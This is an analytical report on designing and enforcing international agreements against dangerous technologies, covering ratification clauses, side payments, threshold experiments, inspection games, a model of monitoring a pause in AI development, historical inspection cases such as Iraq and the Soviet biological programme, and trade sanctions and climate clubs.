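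The test ban treaty required ratification by 44 named states because a ban would have accomplished little without the countries able to test. If any 44 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have entered into force among states with nothing to test. But naming the states gave each of them a veto, including those that wanted no test ban. The NPT required ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, so it could enter into force in 1970 without France and China, which joined in 1992.

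The test ban has had some value even while stalled, since the major powers have kept up a pause in testing without being bound by the treaty. But the pause is fragile. In 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could trigger reciprocal tests, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

A clause that names the states that must ratify protects members better than one that only requires a certain number of ratifications, but it makes the agreement easier to block. Drafters can reduce that risk by keeping the list short, or by letting the states that have ratified vote after some years to bring the agreement into force without the rest. The second option weakens the pressure on the states that are holding out, since they know the others may go ahead without them.

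### Side payments

States differ in what they would give up by joining. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) treats the NPT as an exchange. The nuclear powers want other states to give up the right to build a bomb, and each state requires a certain amount of compensation to do so.

Suppose five states would join in return for payments of at least 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. A single offer that all of them would accept would have to be 10 each, or 50 in total. Separate deals would cost only 17, but the buyers would have to negotiate five of them. A common offer of 1, with an extra 1 for the third state and 2 for the fourth, would cost 7 but leave the fifth state outside.

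Verdier argues that the NPT works like this cheapest design. Countries such as Mexico and Peru, which were at peace with their neighbours, joined for the treaty's ordinary benefits, including access to American fuel for research reactors. The superpowers dealt individually with states that had more to lose. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. A few states stayed out whatever the superpowers offered, and faced penalties. Verdier also finds a statistical link among what states would lose by complying, the individual incentives they received and whether they joined.

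The design has a serious weakness for catastrophic technologies, because the state that requires the largest payment to join is likely to be the one that most wants the weapon. Leaving that state out saves money but would exclude the one that poses the greatest danger. The model also assumes that everyone knows how much each state requires, when governments often can't tell whether a state is motivated by fear or ambition. If payments go to whoever resists longest, other states have a reason to exaggerate their interest in a weapon. Warning signs include demands that rise with each round of negotiation and hints of a weapons programme from states with no earlier one.

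### Exit terms

Easy exit makes joining less risky, which helps attract cautious states. It also lets a member benefit from the agreement until it is ready to build what the agreement bans, and then leave. A state withdrawing from the test ban treaty would have to give six months' notice and explain the "extraordinary events" behind its decision, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). The notice period is twice the NPT's.

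Notice of withdrawal is useful only if the leaving state is still far from having a weapon. If a state needs 12 months to build one from scratch, six months' notice gives the other members 18 months to respond, provided the state doesn't start work until the notice period ends. If it has already lawfully completed ten months of the work as a member, they have only eight. Limits on what members may build are therefore at least as important as the length of the notice period, and so are rules that make a leaving state return equipment it received as a member. Rules on returning equipment are hard to enforce once the state has left.

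Drafters also have to decide how long an agreement should last. Harstad's survey finds that long agreements encourage states to make investments that are worthwhile only if the rules endure, while short ones let members adjust to new information. Being able to adjust matters more when a technology changes quickly, because a limit that is sensible today may be useless in five years. Members can get some of both benefits by renegotiating regularly but keeping the old limits in force until they agree on new ones. Otherwise, a member that wants to escape the limits can simply stall the talks until the limits expire.

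### When everyone knows where the danger begins

In all the examples so far, harm rises gradually as restraint falls. Some dangers may instead have a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that a known threshold can change the problem completely. If every other state does its share, and the combined effort is just enough to avert catastrophe, a state that does less than its share brings the catastrophe on itself. It therefore does its share without any threat of punishment. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since no state can avert the catastrophe alone. This is another stag hunt, and a treaty is a good way for states to coordinate on the better outcome.

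Barrett illustrates this with an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players had €40 each and had to put a total of €120 into a common fund, or face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. They could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one player dropped out, the other five could pay in €84 between them and leave the dropout to choose between paying the last €36 and facing the likely loss. Either way, the dropout could expect to end up with €4, instead of the €20 they would have kept as a member. The threat is credible because the five do better by carrying it out, keeping €23.20 each.

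Uncertainty about the threshold puts states back in a prisoner's dilemma. When nobody knows where the danger begins, one state's extra effort makes disaster only slightly less likely, and that reduction in risk may not justify the effort.

### The threshold experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before choosing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

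Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. With a known threshold of 150 chips and a known loss, eight groups avoided the catastrophe. When only the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group did, whether or not the loss was also uncertain. Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, but contributed about half as much as players who knew the threshold. The result suggests that governments can cooperate without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be, provided they agree on the threshold that triggers it.

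The two groups that failed with a known threshold and a known loss each failed because one player contributed far less than promised. The other nine players in each group lost their money too.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examines how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation collapse. It adds three narrower ranges to the earlier results, bringing the comparison to 500 students. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so in theory a player should buy it. In a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75, so the player should not. The theoretical dividing line is a range of about 15.8 chips.

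| Threshold | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game had between a 30 and an 80 per cent chance of escaping the loss. As predicted, cooperation collapsed between this game and the one with the next wider range. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half but saved no group from the loss. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it becomes very precise. In the experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, however, players cooperated more when they faced an uncertain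 threshold than when they faced none.

For most dangerous technologies, the threshold for catastrophe is very uncertain. Nobody knows how many laboratories can handle a pathogen before one leaks, or at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system. Negotiators can write a clear limit into a treaty, which makes violations easier to recognise. But crossing that limit doesn't itself set off the catastrophe, so the other members still have to punish violators.

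Student subjects are well suited to testing whether incentives alone can change behaviour. The experimenters assigned them to the games at random, checked that they understood the rules and paid them according to the results, so the differences in behaviour between the games almost certainly come from the thresholds. Theory predicted that the students would contribute nothing when the threshold was very uncertain, but many still bought the ten cheap chips.

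The success rates are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The students were anonymous, equal in wealth and power, and played for real only once, with a few euros at stake. They knew the odds exactly, which governments never do. Governments can see at least some of what others do and can reward or punish them for years, which might make them cooperate more than the students did. But every player in these games suffered from the catastrophe and none could gain by causing it, whereas a government that breaks a weapons agreement may expect to benefit.

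## Setting enough inspection to deter secret cheating

Inspection deters secret cheating if the expected loss from being caught outweighs the expected gain from getting away with it. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every violation, but they must find more of them when a cheat has more to gain or less to lose.

### How likely detection has to be

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple version in which a state that complies gets 0. A state that cheats gains *g* if the inspectors miss the violation and loses *f* if they find it. If they find it with probability *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pf* on average. Cheating is therefore no better than complying once *p* reaches *g*/(*g* + *f*).

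| Gain if missed | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 30% |
| 6 | 28 | 18% |
| 14 | 6 | 70% |
| 54 | 6 | 90% |

Heavier penalties can substitute for more inspectors, but only if the state expects the others to impose them. Suppose the others are divided, and the state in the top row thinks there is an even chance that they would do nothing if they found the violation, leaving it with its gain of 6. Its expected loss if caught falls from 14 to 4, and the chance of detection needed to deter it doubles to 60 per cent.

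Deterrence depends on the probability of detecting cheating by the route a state would choose. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of thefts from declared plants but only 5 per cent of secret plants, a state that wants a bomb will build a secret plant. Avenhaus concludes that inspectors should work hardest where a state would gain most from cheating.

### The cost of inspecting and the problem of false alarms

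Avenhaus illustrates the effect of inspection costs with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50, checking 5 per cent of passengers is enough to remove any gain from fare-dodging. But if everybody paid, the operator could save money by ending the checks, and then people would stop paying. In equilibrium, the operator checks 5 per cent of passengers and 2.5 per cent ride without a ticket. Governments face the same temptation to cut inspections when a treaty seems to be working.

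In theory, the fines should just cover the cost of the checks. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away. A cheating state can likewise evade arms inspectors who follow a predictable routine.

False alarms weaken a state's reason to comply, because it may be punished anyway. If inspectors wrongly accuse the state in the top row of the table 10 per cent of the time when it complies, and each false accusation lowers its payoff by 4, complying is worth −0.4 instead of 0. The chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating then rises from 30 to 32 per cent. If false accusations come 40 per cent of the time and each lowers its payoff by 10, the chance needed rises to 50 per cent.

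More sensitive tests detect more cheating but also raise more false alarms. False alarms harm the inspector too, so it would rather not inspect a state it trusts, but a state that expects no inspection will cheat. In Avenhaus's model, some cheating therefore persists when the two sides choose independently. If catching a cheat benefits the inspector 20 times as much as a false alarm harms it, and its tests detect half of all violations and wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest states, the state cheats about 1 per cent of the time.

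The inspector can remove even this by committing itself in advance. It announces how sensitive its tests will be, chooses the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating, and always carries out the inspections. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), calls this inspector leadership. Writing routine inspections into a treaty has a similar effect, because nobody has to decide each year whether to inspect a well-behaved member.

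### Detecting a violation in time to respond

A state that cheats loses nothing if inspectors find the evidence after the weapon is finished and other states can no longer respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes this in its inspection game as a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. If a cheating state needs 12 months to build a weapon and the others need four months to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have eight months to detect the violation.

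The timing of inspections matters as well as their frequency. For example, an agreement might provide for a thorough check every December that finds any violation, and one visit during the year that finds 80 per cent of the violations under way. Suppose also that a state gains more the longer it cheats, and that the penalty for being caught equals 60 per cent of the gain from a full year of cheating. If the visit comes too late, a state that starts cheating in January can expect to gain more than the penalty. If it comes too early, the state can also gain more than the penalty by waiting for the inspectors to leave and then cheating until December. By Avenhaus's formulas, only a visit between late May and the end of June deters both strategies.

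Without a visit, the penalty would have to match the whole year's gain to deter cheating. A well-timed visit lowers the necessary penalty to 56 per cent of that gain. If the state can't tell whether the check has already happened, as with some satellite passes, a penalty of 45 per cent of the gain is enough.

Inspectors can also ignore violations too small to matter. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance of power much less when both sides already have a hundred. The IAEA similarly aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example), and within a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon.

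### How long a pause in AI development could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines the odds of detection with the response window. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either country could secretly continue the banned development.

| What happens | Payoff to a country, before monitoring costs |
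|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the other stays paused | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one side gets ahead and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

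The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time restarts its own programme, and both receive a payoff of 1.0. This threat is credible because the victim would receive only 0.6 if it stayed paused. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if the other side misses the advance and loses 1.5 if the other side detects it in time. By the rule from the simple inspection game, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent.

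At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so that is the leader's response window. Gan treats discovery as a random event and measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would expose a secret advance. A 32 per cent chance of discovery within 12 months requires a rate of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average, which is the minimum needed for deterrence. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, this limits the rate to about 0.056. Monitoring at the minimum rate costs each country about 0.86, which leaves the pause worth 1.64, compared with 1.0 for racing.

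Spending this little on inspection gives little protection if deterrence fails, because a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if each country spent its entire gain from the pause, 1.5, on inspection, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would require each to spend about 5.2, more than three times its gain. The agreement therefore depends on both governments weighing the odds as the model assumes. A leader who was desperate, or too confident of hiding the project, might try anyway and would probably succeed.

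The protection also weakens over time. Both countries stop training stronger models during the pause but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later closes the same gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
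| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The pause stops being worth its monitoring costs at month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If the two countries also agree to do the same safety research and verify it, the date moves to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more and a breakout is less tempting. Halving the price of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, when too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a secret project to catch up. Doubling the price rules out an agreement from the beginning. If restarting takes two months, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs earlier, at month 10.9.

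Rivals with equal compute have less time. A follower six months behind the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the baseline price.

Gan chose these inputs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. They are also sensitive to the assumed dangers. If the risk of catastrophe is much higher, as in the scenario that supplied Gan's timeline, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model omits false alarms, and it counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader, even though the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting.

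The shrinking window depends less on these choices, because as long as compute grows and nothing else changes, a breakout takes less time the later it starts. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the pause lasts only until month 10.9, which suggests that limiting new chips as well as training would make the pause last longer.

### When inspection exposes a state to attack

Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring as its cost. Coe and Vaynman consider that expense trivial next to the cost of an arms race. They are more concerned that inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help their own government win a war. They argue that an agreement must therefore be transparent enough to reveal cheating but secure enough that the inspecting state would not rather exploit what it learns than keep to the agreement.

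Suppose that deterrence needs a 50 per cent chance of detection, and that the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting state.

| Access | Chance of detecting cheating | Inspecting state's payoff from attacking | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 1 | No, cheating pays |
| Visits to declared sites | 55% | 2 | Yes |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 4 | No, attacking pays |

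If deterrence needed 70 per cent, none of these levels of access would work. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave away no military advantage, some level of access would always support an agreement, however tempting the weapon, because a state could give inspectors access to everything. The obstacle is a commitment problem, since the inspecting state cannot bind itself not to use what it sees.

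They find this pattern in talks between the world wars. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and journalists could see a battleship during the years it took to build. These observers could not catch small excesses in tonnage, but navies thought these hardly mattered. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

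The superpowers found a way around the problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for instance, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

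A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying could in principle avoid the trade-off, if both sides trust it and neither can plant spies in it. Better satellites can reduce the need for visits, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so it doesn't always make agreements easier.

### Iraq before and after 1991

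Iraq belonged to the NPT and, as the Washington Institute notes, appeared to comply fully with its inspection duties before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm and gave inspectors far wider access. Within months they uncovered an extensive nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA was already inspecting nuclear material. The earlier inspections checked that declared material was still in place, so Iraq had little reason to fear that anyone would find its undeclared work.

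Inspectors in Iraq needed more than wider access. According to the IAEA's account, its Action Team started with no hard information except filtered leads from national governments. Iraq denied any weapons work until the seventh inspection, in October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995. The inspectors thus relied on a military defeat, foreign intelligence and a family quarrel, and a treaty can't provide any of these.

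The IAEA also failed in 1992 to verify North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material. North Korea refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the NPT. As PNNL recounts, the two cases helped show that the agency was not equipped to detect undeclared activities. The agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, which used its existing powers more fully and proposed new ones. The new powers were adopted in the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states provide more information and give inspectors more access. The protocol is voluntary, as KAS's *Additional Protocol Adopted* explains, so a state planning a secret plant can decline to sign it. Refusing may attract suspicion, but a state may also refuse because it fears spies.

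By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to revive them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam did this to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had no weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes, which was also responsible for guarding him. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places.

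American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this false alarm contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspections is strong, but their conclusion is less certain, because a government that wanted him gone for other reasons might have invaded even after a clean inspection.

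The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows the same trade-off. It allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because visits there could have helped the United States choose targets. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who wanted perfect transparency were asking for terms that Iran could not safely accept.

### Dual-use technology and the Soviet biological programme

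Some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley (2026) discusses in *Proving the Negative*, compare technologies on two attributes. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The other is integration, or how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, the closer look exposes more secrets.

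| | Used for few purposes | Used very widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian use** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites could count them | Warships: spies could count them, and navies kept inspectors out |
| **Hard to tell from civilian use** | Nuclear fuel plants: inspectors must go inside, but learn little about other forces | Biotechnology: inspectors must go inside, and may learn a great deal |

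Nuclear inspection is feasible partly because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold many trade secrets. Daley places the computer clusters that train AI between these two cases, because they are large and visible but may serve companies, spies and armies at once.

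The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which came into force in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, but it was also building up the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and asked for an explanation, but the treaty gave it no right to visit the site. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

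In the inspection game, this treaty carried a low chance of detection and hardly any penalty, so even a modest military gain made cheating worthwhile. The programme stayed largely hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme. When American and British experts toured several Biopreparat laboratories in 1991, they left convinced that the work was for weapons, but their hosts still denied it. Even so, inspectors would have made the programme harder to hide, and a visit to Sverdlovsk soon after the outbreak could have shown that the official story was false. Members of the BWC later tried to negotiate an inspection system. Daley attributes their failure to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, all of which were harder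 to settle because biotechnology was so widely used.

Iraq and the Soviet Union are examples of weak inspection failing to deter cheating, but they don't reveal how often better inspection succeeds. Governments that decided not to cheat because they feared discovery leave little trace, and nobody can count the programmes that remain hidden. Because of this selection effect, the detection probability in the formula can't be reliably estimated from the historical record.

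### Deciding how much doubt to accept

Since nobody can calculate that figure exactly, governments argue over how much inspection is adequate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from the science.

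American opponents of a ban could also point to a real way to evade it, which was to explode a bomb in an underground cavity large enough to weaken the seismic signal. It was much less certain that a state could dig such a cavity, contain the explosion and hide all other signs of the work. Opponents assumed that it could and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

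Demanding certainty can defeat any agreement, because inspectors can never rule out every way of cheating. Under the standard of timely detection, the question is whether a state could carry out enough secret tests to gain an important advantage before the others noticed and responded. A test that a state could hide but learn little from would not justify rejecting the treaty.

The negotiators never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspectors. An international group of scientific experts later spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a full ban, and negotiators used its work in the verification system of the 1996 test ban treaty.

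## Using trade restrictions to bring in states that stay outside

Inspectors can visit only the states that let them in, so governments need another way to influence a state that never joins. They can refuse to trade with it, even though they cannot exclude it from the safety that their own restraint provides. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) explain in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that cooperation on trade is also easier to enforce. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a country that faces a new tariff can retaliate with its own.

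### How a trade threat can tip states into joining

Barrett's 1997 paper *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* shows that a credible threat to restrict trade with non-members, combined with a minimum participation clause, can sustain full cooperation. When the threat works, every state joins and no state loses any trade.

Suppose there are ten states. A state that restrains itself loses 2.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, so it ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had not. Without trade restrictions, the stable agreement in the coalition model described earlier has only three members, and the total gain is 22.5 out of a possible 75. Now suppose the members restrict trade with outsiders, so that each outsider loses 0.3 for every member.

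| Other states that have joined | Net cost of joining | Trade lost by staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Stay out |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Stay out |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Join |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | Join |

The tipping point is five states. Once all ten have joined, each gets 7.5. A state that then left would still get 9 from the others' restraint but would lose 2.7 in trade, leaving it with 6.3.

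If only four states have joined, each would save 1.5 by leaving and lose only 0.9 in trade, so states keep leaving until no members remain. Joining has become a stag hunt, in which everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria. A minimum participation clause leads states to the better equilibrium. If the treaty binds nobody until six states have joined, the first to sign risk nothing, and by the time it takes effect every remaining state gains by joining. Unlike a clause that requires all ten states to join, this one still works if a state refuses, because the states that have joined are supposed to go ahead without it.

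However, even a state that faces trade restrictions from nine members loses only 2.7, so a state that would give up more than that by restraining itself stays out whatever the others do. As with side payments, the state left out is likely to be the one that most wants the weapon.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

The example assumes that restricting trade costs the members nothing. In practice they would lose customers and suppliers, and the outsider might retaliate. Suppose each member also loses 0.3 for every outsider. When five other states are in and four are out, joining costs 2.7, which is the original 1.5 plus 1.2 in lost trade with the four outsiders. Staying out still costs 1.5. The tipping point rises from five members to seven.

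Barrett and Dannenberg show that when outsiders retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half the number of other states. A government that has no idea what the others will do, and thinks each is as likely to join as not, therefore finds it safer to stay out. According to *Boon or Bane?*, most studies that found tariffs effective assumed that outsiders could not retaliate.

Members face a harder decision if the threat fails. Suppose nine states have joined and the tenth refuses. Each member loses 0.3 a year by cutting off trade with it. If the tenth state then gives in, each member gains 1 a year from its restraint, which outweighs the loss. If it never gives in, they lose 0.3 a year for nothing and will be tempted to start trading again, as a stubborn outsider can foresee.

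A threat to restrict trade is much more credible when the restriction itself benefits the members. Restricting trade in a product that causes pollution can prevent leakage, where factories outside the agreement make more of the product as members make less. Refusing to sell an outsider the ingredients for a bomb makes members safer whether or not the outsider joins. A threat to ban trade only in dangerous goods is therefore more credible than a threat to ban trade in general, but the narrower ban usually hurts the outsider less.

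Unlike the ten identical states in the example, real states differ. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in how much fuel they use and how much climate change harms them. It finds that the threat of an embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending largely on how different the groups are. In some cases an embargo would hold together a global agreement that would otherwise collapse, but members would not want to impose the embargo, so their threat is not credible. Payments among the members can sometimes make it credible.

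The ten-state example can illustrate the first two possibilities. A state that loses only 0.2 by restraining itself joins once one other state has, so a much weaker threat would be enough. A state that loses 4 never joins. If two of the ten lose that much, the other eight can still maintain the agreement, but they must either give up trade with both holdouts indefinitely or drop the threat.

Barrett himself later became more doubtful. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that trade restrictions have to be severe to change a country's behaviour, and that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. He also asks who has the right to decide what a country owes the world and how harshly to punish it for refusing. If outsiders consider an agreement unfair, using restrictions to enforce it might only start a trade war. Members might also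 respond to tougher penalties by weakening the treaty's obligations, so that nobody ever has to impose the penalties.

For comparison, the paper describes a trade threat that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The European Union had its own reasons to carry out the threat because the steel tariffs had harmed it directly. When a holdout ignores a climate or weapons treaty, the harm is spread across many countries, so each member would rather leave the punishment to others.

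### Tariffs and participation in climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015) simulated the idea in *Climate Clubs*. Club members price carbon emissions at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, and Nordhaus ran it with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent.

Without a tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent were enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions out.

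Nordhaus analyses the United States' decision on whether to join at a price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent, assuming that the other rich countries have joined.

| Effect on the United States, $ billion a year | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. The tariffs shift the balance towards joining by $52.3 billion. About 70 per cent of that is what the United States would gain by taxing imports from the countries still outside, and the rest comes from avoiding the club's tariffs. The gain from taxing imports disappears as those countries join.

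Nordhaus draws on a standard result in trade economics, that a country can profit from a small tariff on foreign goods as long as the foreigners don't retaliate. Club members therefore gain by carrying out their tariff threat. But Nordhaus assumes in his model that there is no retaliation, and he proposes amending trade law to forbid it. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because fear of retaliation is what keeps countries from raising tariffs. Nordhaus also warns that linking climate to trade could endanger the open trading system, and he presents the simulations as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal.

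The failure at $100 matters most for weapons. A large country might charge itself a tenth of the global carbon price out of self-interest, so joining would raise its price from $2.50 to $25 at a target of $25, and from $10 to $100 at a target of $100. The second increase costs far more, but the harm from the tariff is the same. Giving up a decisive weapon could be a larger sacrifice still. The regions with the most to give up were also the least likely to join. Canada took part in 88 per cent of the simulations with a tariff, and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45 per cent.

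A newer model predicts that more countries would join. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares two ways of using border taxes. Taxes that match the carbon content of imports would deliver only 3.4 per cent of the emissions cut achievable with an ideal global carbon price. A club that uses border taxes to penalise non-members would deliver between 33 and 68 per cent, depending on whether the European Union starts it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. In all three cases, every country ends up complying.

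Nordhaus's example of American coal power helps explain why border carbon taxes do so little. Coal plants are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so foreign border taxes barely affect them. A penalty on all of a country's trade is much harder to escape. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes both, with high tariffs on carbon-intensive products and a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on most other imports from non-members.

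### A laboratory test of linking trade to restraint

Barrett and Dannenberg tested a link between trade and cooperation on 600 students at two German universities, who played in groups of five. In each round, players chose whether to contribute to a common good. Not contributing earned a player 3 more tokens but left the group worse off. In the unlinked game, everyone received the full value of free trade whether or not they contributed. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors lost their trade with each other. Free trade with the whole group was worth 12 tokens a round in one version and 4 in another. The students saw only payoff tables and playing cards, with no mention of trade.

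Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game and then voted four times on which game to play, with five more rounds after each vote. Under the "unilateral" rule, a single vote imposed the link on the whole group. Under the "multilateral" rule, the link took effect only if the votes for it reached the tipping point (three out of five when trade was worth 12, four when it was worth 4), and everyone who had voted for it then had to contribute.

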